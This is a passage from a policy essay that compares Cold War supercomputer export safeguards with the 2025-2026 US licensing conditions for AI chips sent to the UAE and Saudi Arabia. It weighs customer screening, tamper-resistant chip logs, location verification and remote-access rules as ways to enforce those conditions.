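The standard plan added one useful condition, a ban on upgrading the computer without permission. By the 2000s a buyer could make a machine much faster by adding processors. The 2004 guidance described a computer of 69,000 Mtops, which the buyer might have received without a license. If the buyer wanted to add another 140,000 Mtops, the exporter had to apply for a license for the combined system because it exceeded the limit of 190,000. So although raising the limit could release a computer from safeguards, an upgrade could also bring one under them.

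### From the regulations to a web page

On April 24, 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance and set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. For a computer with ordinary processors, this meant a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second. The bureau expected the change to reduce license applications for such computers by about 90 percent, or six applications over six months, which implies that it had been receiving only about seven in that time.

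The same rule deleted the supplement that contained the long list of safeguards, on the grounds that a sample plan was available online. The duty to submit a plan moved to paragraph (c)(2) of Supplement No. 2 to part 748, which covers unusual license applications, but the regulations no longer listed what the plan should contain. The bureau could presumably change the sample without publishing a new rule, but it did not maintain the page carefully. The 2008 version still referred readers to the deleted supplement for the definition of a commercial buyer.

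Paragraph (c)(2) was still in force in August 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, the United States requires safeguards for high performance computers "to ensure that they are used for peaceful purposes". An exporter that applies for a license to send one to a third-tier country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, must include a plan signed by the end-user. The same applies to parts for upgrading computers in those countries. The wording is almost identical to the 2006 text, except that Libya and Sudan are no longer listed, and it still refers exporters to the sample plan on the bureau's website.

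Under federal regulations (eCFR), exporters must also report after delivery when they sell computers above the control limit to third-tier countries, or equipment that enhances computers already there.

The lapse rule is also still in force. It is now section 750.7(i) of the regulations, with "general license" replaced by its modern equivalents, a license exception or no license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *SNAP-R FAQs* extend the rule to "validated end-users", foreign companies approved in advance to receive particular goods without individual licenses. If the government removes the license requirement for one of those goods, the conditions on its continued use end the day the final rule is published. A buyer could therefore sign a safeguard plan today and be released from it if the government later raised the speed limit.

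### Fixing a threshold when performance grows quickly

Between February 1994 and December 2003, the limit for countries on the nuclear list rose from 500 to 190,000 Mtops, doubling about every 14 months on average. If the limit had risen steadily at this rate, a computer rated at *r* times the limit on delivery would have kept its conditions for about 14 × log₂ *r* months. This would have been about 22 months for a computer at three times the limit and less than four years for one at ten times the limit.

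The actual increases came in jumps, so how long a buyer's conditions lasted depended heavily on when it took delivery. A civilian buyer on the nuclear list that received a 1,500-Mtops computer in February 1994 would have been free of its conditions 23 months later, close to the estimate. A buyer that received a 6,000-Mtops computer in December 1995 would have been free within weeks, because the January 1996 reform raised the civilian limit to 14 times its previous level. By the formula, those conditions should have lasted about four years.

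Officials had good reason to raise the limits. If the limit had stayed at 500 Mtops, they would soon have been reviewing sales of ordinary office computers. The Commerce Department's 2002 report recommended setting limits just above the speed that risky buyers could get from other countries. According to the report, the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers, should be easy to control, but slower mass-market machines were difficult to control.

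A computer's availability is a poor measure of its danger. The 1999 policy statement conceded that no definite level of computing power separated militarily useful computers from the rest. GAO found that the government had not worked out what computer performance particular countries would need for military purposes other than nuclear weapons. By 2003, officials had stopped guarding 1,000-Mtops computers because they were widely available rather than because they had become harmless.

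Under the lapse rule, the limit determined both which new sales the government would examine and how long buyers of earlier machines had to keep their promises. Officials raised it mainly to change which new sales they examined, but this automatically changed how long the earlier buyers' promises lasted. They could have prevented this by giving each license a fixed term of, say, five years, during which its conditions would apply regardless of changes to the limit.

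Buyers could fairly have objected to a fixed term. Why pay for guards around a computer when a weapons designer could use an equally fast one that the institute across the street had bought without any? This is a good argument for releasing an ordinary weather service or oil company, but a weaker one for a buyer that the government suspects of weapons work, because that buyer might still need a license for a second machine. The 1996 rules set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, which allowed for this difference, but the single limit of October 2000 did not.

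## What security conditions do AI chip licences for the Gulf carry?

Most of the security conditions on AI chips for the Gulf are secret. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, or the equivalent. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. In July 2026 the department stopped requiring licenses for chips going to the UAE government, G42, a related company called Core42, and eight American technology companies there. This may also have ended the conditions on G42's earlier purchases. Saudi buyers still need licenses. The main public restriction applies worldwide. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply a data center that gives Chinese companies large amounts of computing power.

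### Why the Gulf needed licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in D:4, its country group for missile proliferation risks. Since late 2023 it has required licenses for advanced AI chips going to that group. A separate requirement from the same period covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they are located. BIS (2026) restated the second requirement in guidance on May 31, and a summary on the legal news site Mondaq gave the UAE as an example. A Chinese company's branch in Dubai therefore cannot receive the chips without a license.

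In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme the Biden administration had issued four months earlier. The Trump administration instead dealt with the Gulf governments individually. The same month, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors, and announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power.

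American cloud companies already had chips in the UAE. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that earlier licenses had let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, and that new licenses issued that September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft was also a partner of G42 and had announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

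### The approvals of November 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued on November 19, 2025, allowed G42 and Humain each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Nvidia's GB300 combines two Blackwell AI processors with an ordinary processor, so the limit for each company could be either 35,000 or 70,000 AI processors.

Humain planned to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers it was developing with Elon Musk's xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The approval covered a first installment of about 6 percent.

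The Commerce Department did not identify the data centers or explain what the two companies had to do. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that BIS was "engaging" with them about the requirements and would monitor compliance. This suggests that officials had not settled every detail when they announced the approvals. The requirements were evidently still secret in January 2026, when the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a paper in favor of more AI infrastructure in the Gulf, discussed publicizing them.

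Under the licensing rules in BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the government releases information about license applications only if the secretary of commerce or the under secretary in charge of BIS approves. But BIS can write license conditions into a public regulation, as it did for some chip sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

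PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* summarized the conditions for chip exports to China. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' capabilities. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, and must verify the buyer's physical security, customer checks, and limits on remote access and on the transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The public therefore knows more about the conditions for chips going to China than about those for chips going to two American partners in the Gulf.

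### Chips without licenses

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. For AI chip sales there, the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), created a list of approved recipients and kept the license requirement for everyone else. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the change would also make it easier to sell military equipment, satellites and spacecraft to the UAE.

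| Recipient | Date of approval | Chips allowed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Not published |
| Humain | November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Not published |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | July 2026 | No limit | None |
| G42 and Core42 | July 2026 | No limit | April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | July 2026 | No limit | None |

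The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, is not on the list and still needs licenses, but BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the firm.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which often opposed Cray sales, have no stated role. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record and ability to comply. The rule does not set minimum standards for guarding a data center or vetting its staff.

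The main condition is that the company receiving the chips and "all end users" must be on the list. G42 could therefore transfer servers to Microsoft's subsidiary in the UAE without a license, but not to an unlisted local bank. The public conditions on the two sets of approvals compare as follows:

| Subject | G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | Approved list for the UAE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Security requirements, details secret | None in the rule |
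| Staff | Secret | None in the rule |
| Customers | Secret | Every end user must be on the list |
| Remote access | Secret | No special limit, but a worldwide rule on Chinese companies since November |
| Reporting | Required, details secret | No special reports |
| Inspection | BIS "will monitor compliance" | None in the rule |
| Onward transfer | Secret | To other companies on the list, or with a license |

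The BIS rule also lets the American companies import other controlled goods without individual licenses, including thermal imaging cameras to guard their data centers. It does not require them to install this security equipment.

G42 and Core42 have a different incentive to behave well, because their approval is temporary. According to the rule's preamble, they must apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the deadline as April 10, which is 270 days after the rule was published.

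The rule does not specify how an Emirati company becomes American. Moving the legal headquarters to the United States would give American courts and regulators more power over G42's management, but the chips and most of the people with access to them could stay in Abu Dhabi. Becoming American also may not be enough to keep the approval, which expires automatically unless BIS gives notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

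### Did G42's earlier conditions lapse?

The July rule may have released G42 from the secret requirements on its first 35,000 chips. The 1994 lapse rule, still in force, ends license conditions once exporters can ship the same goods without a license. G42's chips seem to have qualified on July 10, eight months after the approval. Humain's did not, because the July rule covers only the UAE.

This is a literal reading of the regulations, and the government may have kept the requirements in force another way. For example, Commerce could have put them in a separate agreement with G42, or made the company's place on the list depend on meeting them. The July rule doesn't mention the 2025 conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 still has to report to BIS or let anyone inspect its chips. The rule also doesn't provide for lapsed conditions to return if the approval expires in April 2027,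 although new chips would then need a license again.

The older requirement for a security safeguard plan applies only to license applications, which exporters no longer need to submit for G42, so it does not fill this gap.

### The validated end-user program for data centers

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended an existing program for trusted foreign companies to data centers from October 2, 2024. Once BIS has approved a data center, exporters can ship chips to it under a general authorization, without individual licenses.

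Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS would approve an operator only after a "thorough" review. The operator might have to give details of its customers, technology security and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the United States that technology supplied under the program would be safe.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule introduced two new kinds of approval under the validated end-user program, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become universal validated end-users and build data centers in most of the world under one authorization. Companies from other countries, such as the UAE, could become national validated end-users, with approval for particular locations, if their country was not under an American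 arms embargo.

The rule also added a list of security requirements, which was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to the text on CustomsMobile. An operator needs a proven record of, or at least a credible plan for, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, complying with American export law, and respecting human rights. The operator, its parent companies, its subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional capacities must have no ties to military or military-intelligence end-users, as the regulations define them. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule and a year for three of the security paragraphs.

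An approved data center must send reports to BIS, keep records and let officials review those records, including on site. Exporters must tell the center in writing what each shipment contains, so both sides have a record of what should have arrived. The program has its own rule for when the conditions lapse, but officials can still review records of earlier shipments afterward, so an inspector could look for missing chips even if the center had stopped following its other security conditions.

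The program's rules were still in the export regulations in May 2026. In November BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This probably removed the two new kinds of approval and the longer list of requirements but left the original October 2024 program in place. Public accounts of the Gulf approvals do not name any company that has used the program. Companies on the July list have little reason to apply, since they can already get chips without getting a license or agreeing to on-site reviews.

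### Chinese customers and remote access

A Chinese company can train an AI model by renting time on chips in a foreign data center. The July condition about end users probably would not have stopped this. The export regulations define an end user as someone who receives and uses the exported item, and a cloud customer uses a chip without receiving it.

BIS dealt with this problem in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department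 and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American rules use for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. G42's original allowance was 35,000 chips, all considerably faster than the H100, so Chinese companies could have used less than 2 percent of that computing power without a license.

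Data centers that share work over a network count as one for this purpose. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected centers. This setup would be poorly suited to training a single large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it would work well for running many copies of a trained one.

The control also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips, and the operator must get a license even if it was not a party to the original sale. The control probably also covers the approved companies in the UAE, because it restricts a particular end use and the July rule did not exempt them from controls of that kind.

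Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster said some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

The restriction exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users of a shopping site or social network see. Chinese internet companies need a lot of computing power for these systems, and BIS judged that this use did not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. Many cloud companies know only who the customer is and how many chips it has rented.

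A Chinese company could also try to hide behind an intermediary. The exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, although its duty to investigate customers makes it harder to stay ignorant on purpose. The rule's success will depend largely on how well data centers check who owns their customers.

### Smuggling, staff and the politics of the deals

Chips can also leave the Gulf physically. The UAE is a major shipping hub, and BIS acknowledged in its July rule that illicit buyers could exploit the country's transport network to divert sensitive goods. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and it praised the UAE's own system for controlling trade in sensitive goods. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's commitments to protect American technology among BIS's reasons for the upgrade.

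In November, BIS added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought chips sent there were more likely than usual to be diverted. Saudi buyers and unapproved UAE buyers already needed licenses, so the absence of Saudi Arabia and the UAE from this list is not evidence that BIS considers them safer.

Disloyal staff are a harder problem than server theft, because a system administrator could open an account for a barred customer or copy a model's weights without moving any hardware. The validated end-user program addressed this risk through its personnel standards and its ban on certain military and intelligence ties. The July list includes nothing similar, but the secret conditions for G42 and Humain may.

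G42's past made these concerns more pressing. Members of Congress had questioned its connections with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and in early 2024 G42 announced that it had sold its investments in China. Selling those investments does not show who can log in to G42's computers.

Critics have also asked whether the approvals served private interests. A CNBC article, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), reported that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its possible risks to national security. The financial connection is a good reason for Congress to ask questions, but the article does not show that it influenced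 the decision.

Supporters have mostly defended the deals on strategic and commercial grounds. The Commerce Department argued that the 2025 approvals would promote American leadership in AI. The Middle East Institute paper described a "compute marathon" in which the United States needs data centers abroad to outscale China. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the authorization reflected the confidence behind the two countries' cooperation, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The July rule cited the UAE's help against Iran and its more than $1 trillion of investments in the United States.

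These are reasons to want a close relationship with the UAE, but they are weaker evidence that its data centers are secure, since a friendly government can still have a dishonest contractor or a careless cloud company. Inspection results would be better evidence, but the July rule includes none from Gulf data centers, and no reports of breaches either.

### Proposals to make chips report their location

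Some members of Congress want to use the chips to help detect smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to report signs of diversion or tampering. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

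One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 6,400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, and the round trip by fiber would take at least 64 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. But the method fails if someone extracts the key, and a chip disconnected from the network cannot reply. An inspector would then have to find out whether it was stolen, broken or switched off.

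Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking and remote "kill switches" in August 2025, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That December, it announced optional software that would let data-center operators monitor their chips, including the chips' location. Operators could use this to find missing equipment, but smugglers could decline to install it.

The July 2026 rule did not require the approved companies in the UAE to use location verification. Verification would have helped mainly against the theft or resale of chips, but it would not have revealed a forbidden customer using them remotely, because a chip in Abu Dhabi gives the same location whether its user is there or in Shanghai.

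## Which supercomputer safeguards could work for AI chips?

Customer screening and tamper-resistant usage logs are the supercomputer safeguards most likely to work for AI chips in the Gulf, especially if an American company runs the data center. Checking every program, as the strictest Cray plans required, would take far too many people at a busy site. Withholding maintenance would work slowly, because a data center can keep most of its chips running without the maker's engineers. Training a very large AI model is much easier to notice than a short weapons calculation on a Cray, because it takes thousands of linked chips and several weeks.

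### The conditions side by side

The table compares the strictest supercomputer plan, drawn from the 1996 list and the later standard plan, with the terms for chips in the Gulf. Most of the terms for G42 and Humain are secret, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which criticizes the July 2026 rule, reported that export licenses had limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE.

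| Condition | Strict supercomputer plan | G42 and Humain licenses, 2025 | Approved UAE recipients, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the machine | Buyer's staff, guided by the exporter's | Unknown | The recipient decides |
| Who may use it | Approved individuals only | Unknown | Listed end users, which probably leaves out cloud customers |
| Remote access | None without Commerce's permission | Limits on China reported for the UAE, details unknown | Worldwide limit on Chinese companies |
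| Approval of programs | Before each program runs at full power | Unknown | None |
| Logs | Inspected daily, kept at least a year | Reports required, contents unknown | No special logs |
| Inspection | At short notice, at least yearly | BIS "will monitor compliance", method unknown | None in the rule |
| Maintenance and spare parts | Exporter only, few spares on site | Unknown | No special limits |
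| Expansion | No upgrade without permission | Up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent | No limit |
| Host government's role | Certifies the buyer's declaration | Unknown | Works with an American export control officer |
| Penalty for breach | Loss of license, parts and support | Unknown, beyond ordinary export penalties | Ordinary export penalties |

The worldwide limit on Chinese companies has also applied to Humain since November 2026. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of G42's chips had arrived before the July rule. Most of G42's chips may therefore never come under the secret conditions, even if that batch still does.

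### From one machine to 35,000 chips

A Cray was a single large machine that few people could install or repair. Goodman and colleagues contrasted such machines with ordinary microprocessors. Hundreds of those could fit in a suitcase, and owners replaced them when they failed. AI chips are in between. They need large servers, power and cooling to be useful, but a smuggler can remove them one server at a time.

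Just Security estimated that 35,000 of the approved chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. Ten inspectors, each reading one serial number a minute, could check the whole site in a little over eight working days. A full check is therefore feasible, but a partial one could easily miss 350 chips, or 1 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, performs about as well as 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the missing chips would match at least 875 H100s, more than the roughly 750 that Chinese companies can use remotely in one data center before the operator needs a license. Iranian drones and missiles have also struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, so an inspector might have to determine whether missing equipment was stolen or destroyed in an attack.

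Reviewing the work is much harder than counting the chips. The following comparison rests on assumed workloads, since the number of jobs varies enormously from site to site:

- A reviewer works 220 days a year, seven hours a day.
- A university's X-MP runs 200 jobs a day.
- The Gulf site has 35,000 chips, with 28,000 busy at any time.
- A small AI job uses eight chips for two hours, and a large one uses 2,800 chips for two days.
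- A chatbot at the site answers 10 million requests a day, probably far fewer than it could handle.

| Site and work | Items a day | Time to review each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-MP, university jobs | 200 | 10 minutes | 8 |
| Gulf site, large training jobs | 5 | 7 hours | 8 |
| Gulf site, small jobs | 42,000 | 10 minutes | 1,660 |
| Gulf site, chatbot requests | 10 million | 1 minute | 39,500 |

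Ten minutes is not long enough to understand an unfamiliar scientific program. If each review took an hour, the X-MP would need 47 reviewers, and the Gulf site would need almost 10,000 for small jobs. The Abu Dhabi campus is eventually supposed to use five gigawatts, enough for about 1.75 million chips at the same power per chip. Reviewing small jobs there would take about 83,000 people, even at ten minutes each.

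The number of reviewers needed depends much more on the number of separate jobs than on the number of chips. A site that trains a few large models needs no more reviewers than the X-MP did. For a chatbot, monitors could approve the program once and treat users' requests as data. The Cray plans required guards to sample data at random. Checking one request in 10,000 would take only about four people, but they would be reading users' private conversations.

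### A ban on a purpose and a limit on size

The conditions also depend on what the government wants to forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's standard plan prohibited certain weapons work even if it took little computing, so a monitor had to know what each program was for.

A limit on training large models can be based on the number of computing operations used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes two such thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. An official can estimate how many operations a training run used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without reading the program.

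If chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed during training and a GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the whole 35,000-chip site would take about 33 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese customer restricted to the equivalent of 750 H100s would need more than ten years. A customer could hardly do a run of that size at the Gulf site without the operator noticing.

A size limit would not stop someone from using a finished model to plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon, which might take only a few chips. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that those with the most computing power will probably stay ahead and can use their models to build defenses, so regulators should keep adjusting the threshold to track the most capable systems. Moving the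 threshold is a reasonable way to regulate frontier training, but it offers little protection against a model that is already dangerous and can now be reproduced with little computing.

Washington has also tried to control the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a license to supply Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere. In November 2026, BIS removed the separate export classification for model weights along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

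### An American operator

Cray's staff had a reason to be on site because the company maintained the machines it made. Nvidia mostly sells chips for others to run, so the closest equivalent would be an American cloud company that operates the data center. Its staff could see which accounts used the most chips, whether servers had disappeared, and whether someone had opened an account without the usual checks. They would probably miss a forbidden calculation inside an approved customer's encrypted work, or a colleague who helped a barred user.

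Goodman and colleagues thought reputable Western companies would police themselves because violations brought legal trouble and bad publicity. That was often true, but not always. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how the Soviet Union illegally obtained computer-controlled machine tools from suppliers in Japan and Norway in the early 1980s. The suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at Soviet sites until 1984. The suppliers' engineers were very well placed to report the violation, but doing so would have meant reporting their own employers.

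If Americans ran the computers, the host country would lose much of its control. An Emirati ministry would have to trust a foreign company with its data, and a dispute with Washington could interrupt its services. India rejected American operators for its weather-forecasting Cray in 1986. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but a change of shareholders would not make Americans the operators.

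The United States could also keep the chips and sell only access to them. Goodman and colleagues judged that the risk of diversion was lowest when foreigners used government-run computers in the United States or another NATO country. Selling access would largely prevent theft of the hardware, and the operator could close an account at once. Customer screening would still be necessary, and Gulf governments that want their own data centers would probably refuse the arrangement.

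### Customer screening

Screening suits AI data centers because customers who could train the largest models have to rent so much equipment that an operator can notice them without sophisticated monitoring. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which opposes the chip controls, cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project that would use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion.

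Users could still get around the screening through intermediaries or unconnected data centers. A legitimate customer could also run a program for someone else. The 1996 supercomputer conditions prohibited this, and a similar clause in cloud contracts would be useful but hard to enforce.

Some licenses for chip sales to China already contain screening conditions, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether the government can enforce them. BIS would need enough staff to check a sample of the customer records and investigate who owns the companies listed in them.

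The loss of privacy would be moderate if operators checked only large customers. Operators would have to collect ownership records and might have to give the American government a list of clients, including companies that compete with American ones. Screening by ownership also excludes harmless work, as the ban on proscribed nationals did.

### Logs that the operator cannot alter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip export controls assume officials can verify how buyers use the chips, detect diversion and stop barred users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide no means of doing any of this. Logs produced by the chips could fill part of the gap.

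A Cray's logs depended on an operating system that the buyer could not alter. An AI chip could instead sign each record with a secret key stored in its hardware, so an inspector could detect later changes. The record might include the chip's identity, the time, how much arithmetic it performed and which other chips it exchanged data with. One record per chip per minute would come to about 50 million a day at the Gulf site. Software could easily search these records for groups of thousands of chips that worked together for weeks.

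Such logs would be good evidence of a large training run, and gaps in them could show that someone had disconnected or removed chips. They would not show whether the model was for medicine or military intelligence. They would also miss small jobs, and someone who extracted the keys could forge records.

Customers would lose less privacy than if inspectors read their programs and data, but a foreign government could still learn from the logs when a customer was training a model and roughly how large the model was. The UAE's armed forces can receive chips under the July rule and would probably object to sending such records abroad. An inspector could instead keep the records at the site under a joint seal and take away only a list of unusually large jobs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that controls built into chips would give rival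 countries another reason to develop their own computing industries. Buyers could plausibly do the same, given India's response to the limits on its Cray.

### Withholding support

After a Cray supercomputer was delivered, Washington could still threaten to withdraw the company's engineers if the buyer broke the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar penalty for AI chips, in which violators could lose access to firmware updates (the maker's changes to the software built into a chip). Other safeguards would still be needed to detect violations.

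Withholding replacement chips would also take a long time to hurt the buyer. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and none were replaced, about 30,000 of the original 35,000 would still work after three years. Old firmware might contain security flaws, but withholding the fixes would expose innocent customers along with the violator. A remote switch could stop the chips immediately, but it would also let a foreign government or a hacker shut down a country's hospitals and banks if they relied on the same data center.

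The threat of withholding maintenance is stronger for the machines that make chips because, like a Cray, they depend on expert service. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop the equipment makers Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining their products at Chinese factories.

For Gulf buyers, future chips are a better equivalent of Cray's spare parts than software updates are. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security, so delaying the next shipment would matter much more to it than withholding an update. The United States could release chips in installments after satisfactory inspections, as Goodman and colleagues proposed for Russian supercomputer centers. Since the July rule, however, the main opportunity to set terms for G42 will come when its approval expires in April 2027.

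### Common rules among suppliers

In the 1980s the United States needed Japan's cooperation because Japanese companies sold comparable supercomputers. The market for AI chips is more concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American companies accounted for 96 percent of global AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Washington could therefore impose one set of conditions on nearly all the suppliers without negotiating a treaty.

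Huawei, the remaining supplier, is a bigger problem than Japan was. As a Chinese company, it would be unlikely to enforce rules meant to keep computing power from China. If it could make enough competitive chips, Gulf buyers could use its offers to bargain for easier terms, as India did with its interest in a Japanese supercomputer.

Common rules would also have to cover the countries that host the data centers. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the treatment that the UAE received. Agreed minimum conditions would discourage them from weakening their checks to attract customers. If governments shared their license refusals, they could detect a buyer that tried one country after another, though not one that used a new front company each time. Sharing would expose buyers' plans to several governments, and each host would lose some freedom to set its own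 policy.

### Does the Cold War comparison hold?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes controls on the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a precedent. It credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes from such weapons rare, and proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and add security features to their firmware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison between chips and nuclear bombs "lousy", according to the Internet Governance Project, which agrees with him but notes that his position suits Nvidia's interests. Huang is right that most uses of AI chips are harmless. Supercomputers are the closer precedent because most of their uses were harmless too, which is why they had conditions of use rather than a general ban.

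Other critics accept the comparison with Cold War technology controls but think it counts against controlling chips. James Lewis, in CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, recalls that buyers could get around the Mtops limits by combining slower chips, that officials had to keep raising the thresholds, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* adds that chip sales are hard to restrict because manufacturers make billions of chips.

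The point about billions of chips is weaker for AI training, because ordinary processors are a poor substitute for thousands of fast, closely linked ones. But scale still makes control harder. Goodman and colleagues recommended greatly reducing controls on any technology that had sold 100,000 units, unless there was a compelling reason to keep them. By May 2025, a single xAI data center reportedly had 200,000 H100s.

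Historians also disagree about how much the Cold War controls achieved. A Hoover Institution summary reports that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large effect. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a more favorable view from Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology and thought the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. The paper also argues that the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it obtained, while Chinese companies are good at it. If so, a leak of AI chips to China would do more damage than a similar leak to the Soviet Union would have done.

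These arguments are mainly about whether refusing to sell can keep a rival behind, and are less relevant to whether a friendly buyer's promises can be enforced. One of Lewis's examples is more relevant to enforcement. Until 1997 the United States let China launch American-made satellites, and China allowed dozens of American experts to inspect and monitor the launches. Lewis concedes that China improved its rockets, but says the United States gained useful intelligence from the access.

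In *Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues*, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department during the 1996 reform, argues for examining each case and country separately rather than relying on friendly relations alone. He calls the presidential adviser David Sacks "naive" for believing that Saudi Arabia and the UAE will be reliable users of American chips.
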